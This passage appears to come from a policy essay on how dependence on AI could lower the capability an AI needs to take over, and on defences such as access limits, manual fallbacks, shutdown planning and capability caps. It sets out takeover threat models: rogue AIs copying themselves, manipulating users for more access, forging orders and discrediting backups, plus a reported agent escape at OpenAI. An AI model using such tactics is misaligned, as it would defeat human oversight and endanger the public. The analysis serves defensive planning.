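In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform.

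In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's largest economic and social effects would take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to use them happen at different speeds. They expected people to remain in control and a growing share of jobs to consist of supervising AI.

If they are right, hospitals and power companies will keep their trained staff and manual controls for at least the next few years, and early failures will give them a chance to change course. People may also keep doing some kinds of work for much longer. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it has improved rapidly, and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written. If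 this gap lasts, people will keep practising the judgement they would need in a crisis.

Alexander agrees that adoption is hard but thinks it may get faster. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for those jobs, and AI has so far spread faster than computers did by nearly every measure. Companies that adopt computers have to hire specialists to install and maintain them, whereas a capable AI could do much of that work itself.

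Even with slow adoption, the danger of relying on AI depends on how capable AI becomes. If adoption takes thirty years and models improve throughout, then by the time society depends deeply on AI, the systems may be powerful enough to win against any society, as the first objection assumes. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. A lower takeover threshold would matter most if AI levels off well below superintelligence, because society could then spend decades relying more and more on moderately capable systems.

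Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depends on supervisors who can recognise when an AI is wrong and know what to do without it. Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without AI after their clinics had introduced it, which suggests that people can lose some of this ability while still officially in charge. Adoption could also be slow on average but fast in armies, which matter most in a coup.

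The argument gives reason to think that deep dependence is unlikely in the next few years, especially in dangerous work, where organisations adopt new technology most slowly. It gives less reason to think that a dependent society would be safe. Kapoor and colleagues do not assume it would be, since they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### People could resist before dependence becomes deep

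Public opposition might stop dependence from going far. In an August 2026 paper, Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, and also Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He accepts that they describe how changes in one part of society can worsen problems in another. But he objects that in their scenarios this feedback always increases the danger, and that they leave out social processes that could slow or reverse it.

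Social responses to AI start with how people interpret its effects on them. People who lose jobs or freedoms may organise, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Countries also adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, so Jedlička doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. He thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough to change how AI develops.

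If he is right, prior erosion might never go far enough to lower the takeover threshold much. Uneven adoption could also help, because an AI that overpowered one dependent country would still face others that could run without AI. But these countries would need some way to reach the AI. A self-sufficient farming nation might be hard to rule but could do little about data centres on another continent.

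Opposition can also fail. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and that a revolt may strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. He expects AI to have defenders, including companies and workers whose income depends on it and people attached to AI companions. A misaligned AI might find allies in such a divided society, as Cortés did among the Aztecs' enemies. Early choices can also be hard to undo, even if people later want to. Jedlička's example is the railway gauge that Britain's Parliament adopted in 1846, which later became the standard in the United States too.

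He says that AI could attempt a takeover regardless of public debate, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His critique is a good reason to doubt that deep dependence is inevitable, but in it he does not dispute the separate claim that a dependent society would be easier for an AI to overpower.

### There could be nothing left to seize

Gradual disempowerment could go so far that people had no power left to lose. If AI systems made every important decision and nobody could change course, a takeover would in effect already have happened. An AI coup would only replace one set of rulers that people could not remove with another, so even a very low capability threshold for a coup would do little further harm.

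This is right about the end of the process, but most of the danger could come earlier, while people still have a lot to lose. As an invented example, suppose people rate life in a self-reliant society at 100, life in a dependent society at 60 and life after a hostile takeover at 10. They would lose 90 from a takeover in the first society and 50 in the second. If the AI's chances of success are 0.0002 and 0.081, as in the earlier worked example, the expected loss from one attempt is 0.018 in the self-reliant society and about 4 in the dependent one. The expected loss is more than 200 times higher in the dependent society, even though people there have less to lose, because the AI is much more likely to win.

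The same figures support part of the objection. People have already lost 40 through dependence, about ten times the expected loss from the takeover attempt, so preventing gradual disempowerment would matter more than preventing a coup. This changes if dependence makes people richer, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If people rated life in the dependent society at 110, they would have lost nothing by becoming dependent, and the expected loss from an attempt would rise to about 8.

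People who have lost most of their influence may also be able to regain it. Their governments might still own the data centres and have the legal right to withdraw an AI's authority, even if they rarely used that right. These governments could spend ten years training people to do essential work again, as long as no AI could stop them.

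## Ways to keep takeover hard while using AI

Most proposals either limit what people hand over to AI or preserve people's ability to resist it. Others leave society as it is and limit how capable AI may become. Keeping the ability to operate without AI is safer than planning to recover it, because a country that had lost this ability could rebuild it only if no AI interfered.

### Limits on what AI may control

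Stix and colleagues recommend treating critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings. Before deploying an AI in these settings, operators should work out how a fault could spread to other systems, including ones that contain no AI. The paper also recommends ruling out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

For any other use, the operator should ask whether the task requires each kind of access, list everything that access would let the AI do, and block whatever the task doesn't need. An AI that predicts when transformers will fail needs to read sensors but not to open breakers. An AI that plans an army's supply convoys doesn't need access to the army's weapons. Operators should also expect a capable AI to talk its users into giving it more access, so it would probably help if someone who doesn't work with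 the AI every day had to approve such changes.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) proposes matching human involvement to the stakes. AI can handle low-risk or very fast tasks alone, and people can supervise it during routine operation. People should take part in each high-consequence decision and take command when something unexpected happens. The paper warns that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis, so people who take command only in emergencies need to practise.

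These limits make AI less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to gradually weaken them until society reaches a state of vulnerability. For that stage, they recommend emergency plans that are easy to activate, thorough testing before deployment, and monitoring by both people and AI.

### Fallback capacity that works

Many organisations have a plan for working without their computers, but the plan may no longer work. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has closed the manual process or let it decay. A real fallback needs staff who can do the job without AI and who practise often enough to keep that skill. Essential services also need manual controls and enough stock to last while people work more slowly.

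Removing an AI does not bring the old skills back. According to *AI Debris* (2026), an organisation that removes one may find that it lacks skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and the confidence to decide without a machine. Organisations would do better to discover this while the AI still works. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests tracking how well people perform unaided after months of using AI. Researchers could also insert errors into an AI's output and record whether users notice, whether human help arrives, and how long recovery takes.

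Financial regulators already require something similar for computer failures. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must test their continuity plans at least once a year and plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. British financial firms must set the longest disruption they could tolerate to each important service and, since March 2025, must be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. But a bank could meet such rules by switching to another AI, without keeping anyone who can do the work by hand.

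Some countries also prepare for national emergencies. Switzerland makes importers hold several months' supply of staple foods and fuel, which costs roughly 10 to 15 francs per inhabitant a year. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep €70 in cash per adult and €30 per child, enough for about three days if electronic payments fail. These measures are cheap, but they only help for a few days or months. Keeping enough trained people to run a power grid or a hospital without AI would cost far more.

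Real emergencies show how well backups work:

- **Ireland's health service, May 2021.** Ransomware forced the service to shut down its computers. Staff went back to paper and kept emergency care going, but hospitals cancelled many appointments. Restoring all the servers took about four months, even though the attackers handed over the decryption key within a week.
- **Portugal's power grid, April 2025.** A blackout hit the whole country. Portugal had contracts with two power stations that could restart without outside electricity, and both needed several attempts. Nearly all customers had power again by midnight, about twelve hours after the blackout began.
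- **South Korea's government data centre, September 2025.** A fire took more than 600 government systems offline. It also destroyed an online document store for civil servants that had no outside backup. Some systems were still down a month later.

In Ireland and Portugal, people who still knew how to do the work kept serious failures from getting much worse. None of these emergencies involved an opponent that kept attacking during the recovery, as a misaligned AI might.

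*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that failures are inevitable, so what matters is whether they die out or grow. In a simple model, if each failed service brings down 0.5 others on average, one initial failure leads to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 failures in total. At an average of 0.9 the total is 10, and at 1 or above the failures can spread without limit. Fallback capacity lowers this average because, for example, a hospital that can work on paper keeps running when its AI supplier fails.

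### Preparing for a shutdown

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what people should do once an AI is operating outside anyone's control. It divides cases where the AI deliberately works against people into four situations, based on how capable the AI is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure.

| | Not deeply embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | A swarm of modest agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and household devices |
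| More capable | An AI that has just escaped and still depends on servers people can identify | A rogue AI that may control money or equipment and has prepared for countermeasures |

The top right cell is closest to a weak AI in a dependent society. Each agent is unsophisticated, but people would struggle to get rid of them all.

Gruetzemacher recommends responding to a hostile AI in escalating steps: first isolating single systems, then shutting down networks and computing, and finally power and industry. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. If a circuit breaker fails, it should disconnect the AI by default, which is safe only where people can carry on without the AI.

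Once people have contained a hostile AI, they must eliminate it before restoring services, or it may start up again. Food and fuel stocks would therefore have to last through both the shutdown and the search for hidden copies.

Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds of resilience. The first keeps recovery possible. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that software cannot override. An AI that turned an army's robots against their owners would have to win before the authorisation expired, or capture the equipment that renews it.

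The other kind reduces the harm a shutdown would do, starting with food, medicine and power. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will authorise drastic measures more readily if they expect the damage to be manageable. In the earlier example of a dependent society, a shutdown might kill 2 million people, so officials needed to think the chance of a real takeover was above 1 in 5 before ordering one. If stockpiles and rehearsals cut the expected deaths to 200,000, a chance above 1 in 50 would be enough, and the AI would have to hide its intentions much better to avoid a shutdown.

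He also claims that resilience could deter an AI that weighs its chances, because an attempt would be less likely to succeed and failure would leave the AI worse off. With the earlier figures, an AI that expected people to keep running it after a failed attempt would try with any chance of success above 20%. If people could manage without it and switch it off for good, it would need a chance above 60%.

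Nobody has tested this claim. Deterrence works only on an AI that judges its odds well, and Mythos 5's biased reasoning gives some reason to doubt that an AI would. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI expecting replacement may take large risks. A more patient AI might first persuade people that their backups were a waste of money. His framework leaves out how people would detect and verify an incident, and says little about how countries would coordinate.

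### More than one supplier

Using several AI suppliers protects an organisation if one of them fails or defects, but it has to pay for spare capacity. If it divides its work equally among *n* suppliers and wants the rest to cope without any one of them, it needs

*n* ÷ (*n* − 1)

times its normal capacity. That is twice as much with two suppliers, 1.5 times with three and 1.25 times with five. But each extra supplier also brings its own contracts, security checks and staff training, and gives intruders another way in. Some of the work will also go to a model that isn't the best available.

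*The AI Resilience Gap* recommends that firms connect to models through an interface that makes it easier to switch providers. But if every bank bought that interface from the same company, it could itself become a target for seizure.

Models from different suppliers may also share a flaw, since they often make the same mistakes. Buyers would learn more by testing whether their models fail on the same cases than by counting suppliers. And if all the AI systems have to be switched off together, having several suppliers doesn't replace human skill.

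### Can hardening stop a much stronger AI?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory, which would keep it from being nearly omnipotent. For example, software can't turn a handle that has no motor, however intelligent it is. Building on their work, Gruetzemacher wants to close off the attacks that would be certain to succeed, so that even a superintelligence would have to rely on uncertain ones, such as persuading people.

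Suppose four people must all agree before anyone can restart a power station, and an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, the AI has a 0.8% chance of persuading all four. But the same forged order might convince everyone, and then the AI's chance could be as high as 30%.

Hardening may well fail against a much stronger opponent. Human attackers have already got past some of the best-known safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Encryption doesn't help if an attacker tricks the person who holds the key. A superintelligence might also arrive before people have finished securing thousands of power stations, laboratories and water plants, or invent a weapon that nobody has prepared for.

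These objections are much weaker for AIs of moderate ability, which dependence could make dangerous. Hardening might therefore keep the capability needed for takeover from falling, even if it could never stop a superintelligence from taking over.

### Limits on capability alone

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on AI capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). AI companies would agree how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The post does not set the first limit or name anyone to enforce it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of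 the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, and lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and gives Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which expresses the same thing on a different scale. But loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for good results.

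Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays Kaplan's evidence from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked it while allowing the more capable o3. Such a limit might also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe.

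In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how fast AI capability could still grow under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

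Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover more than perplexity does, but none measures how well society could cope without AI.

A capability limit prevents takeover only while it stays below the takeover threshold, and the threshold may fall. In this invented example, growing dependence lowers the threshold by 4 points a year, while the leaky limit lets capability rise by the same amount.

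| Years from now | Takeover threshold | Capability under a firm limit | Capability under a leaky limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

The firm limit stops protecting people after ten years, although no AI has become more capable. The leaky limit lasts only five. Altman and Brockman's principle that limits may loosen as human abilities grow could account for this if it also required limits to tighten as people lose the ability to manage without AI. Regulators would then need to measure that ability, for example by running drills to find out how long each essential service takes to replace its AI.

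### Who pays for the backups

The main obstacle to most of these measures is that they cost money every year and may never be needed. Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year on staff who can process payments by hand, and there is a 1% chance each year of a crisis in which they are needed. In that crisis they would save the bank $200 million and everyone else $5 billion. On average the staff are worth $2 million a year to the bank and $52 million to society as a whole. The bank will be tempted to lay them off, and if it keeps them, a rival without such staff can charge less.

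A rule that applies to every competitor removes this disadvantage. Swiss importers can pass on the cost of their emergency stocks because their competitors have the same obligation. Governments could also pay for backups directly, as they pay for fire brigades. Either approach works only within a government's jurisdiction, so a country that keeps expensive human staff may still lose business to one that doesn't.

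AI developers have the same problem. In September an agent escaped from a restricted training environment at OpenAI. The company then paused work on its strongest models for a time, Constantin reports, and it says the pause set it back against competitors. It wants common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in late November, according to Faisal. Both companies have shown that they can slow down briefly on their own, but a few weeks' delay is a much smaller sacrifice than keeping a second workforce for decades.

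Armed forces have more reason than companies to keep fallback capacity, because they expect enemies to attack their technology. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Competition between armies may therefore preserve some of the skills people would need against an AI. It is less likely to preserve human control over weapons, since a commander who waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to one who doesn't.
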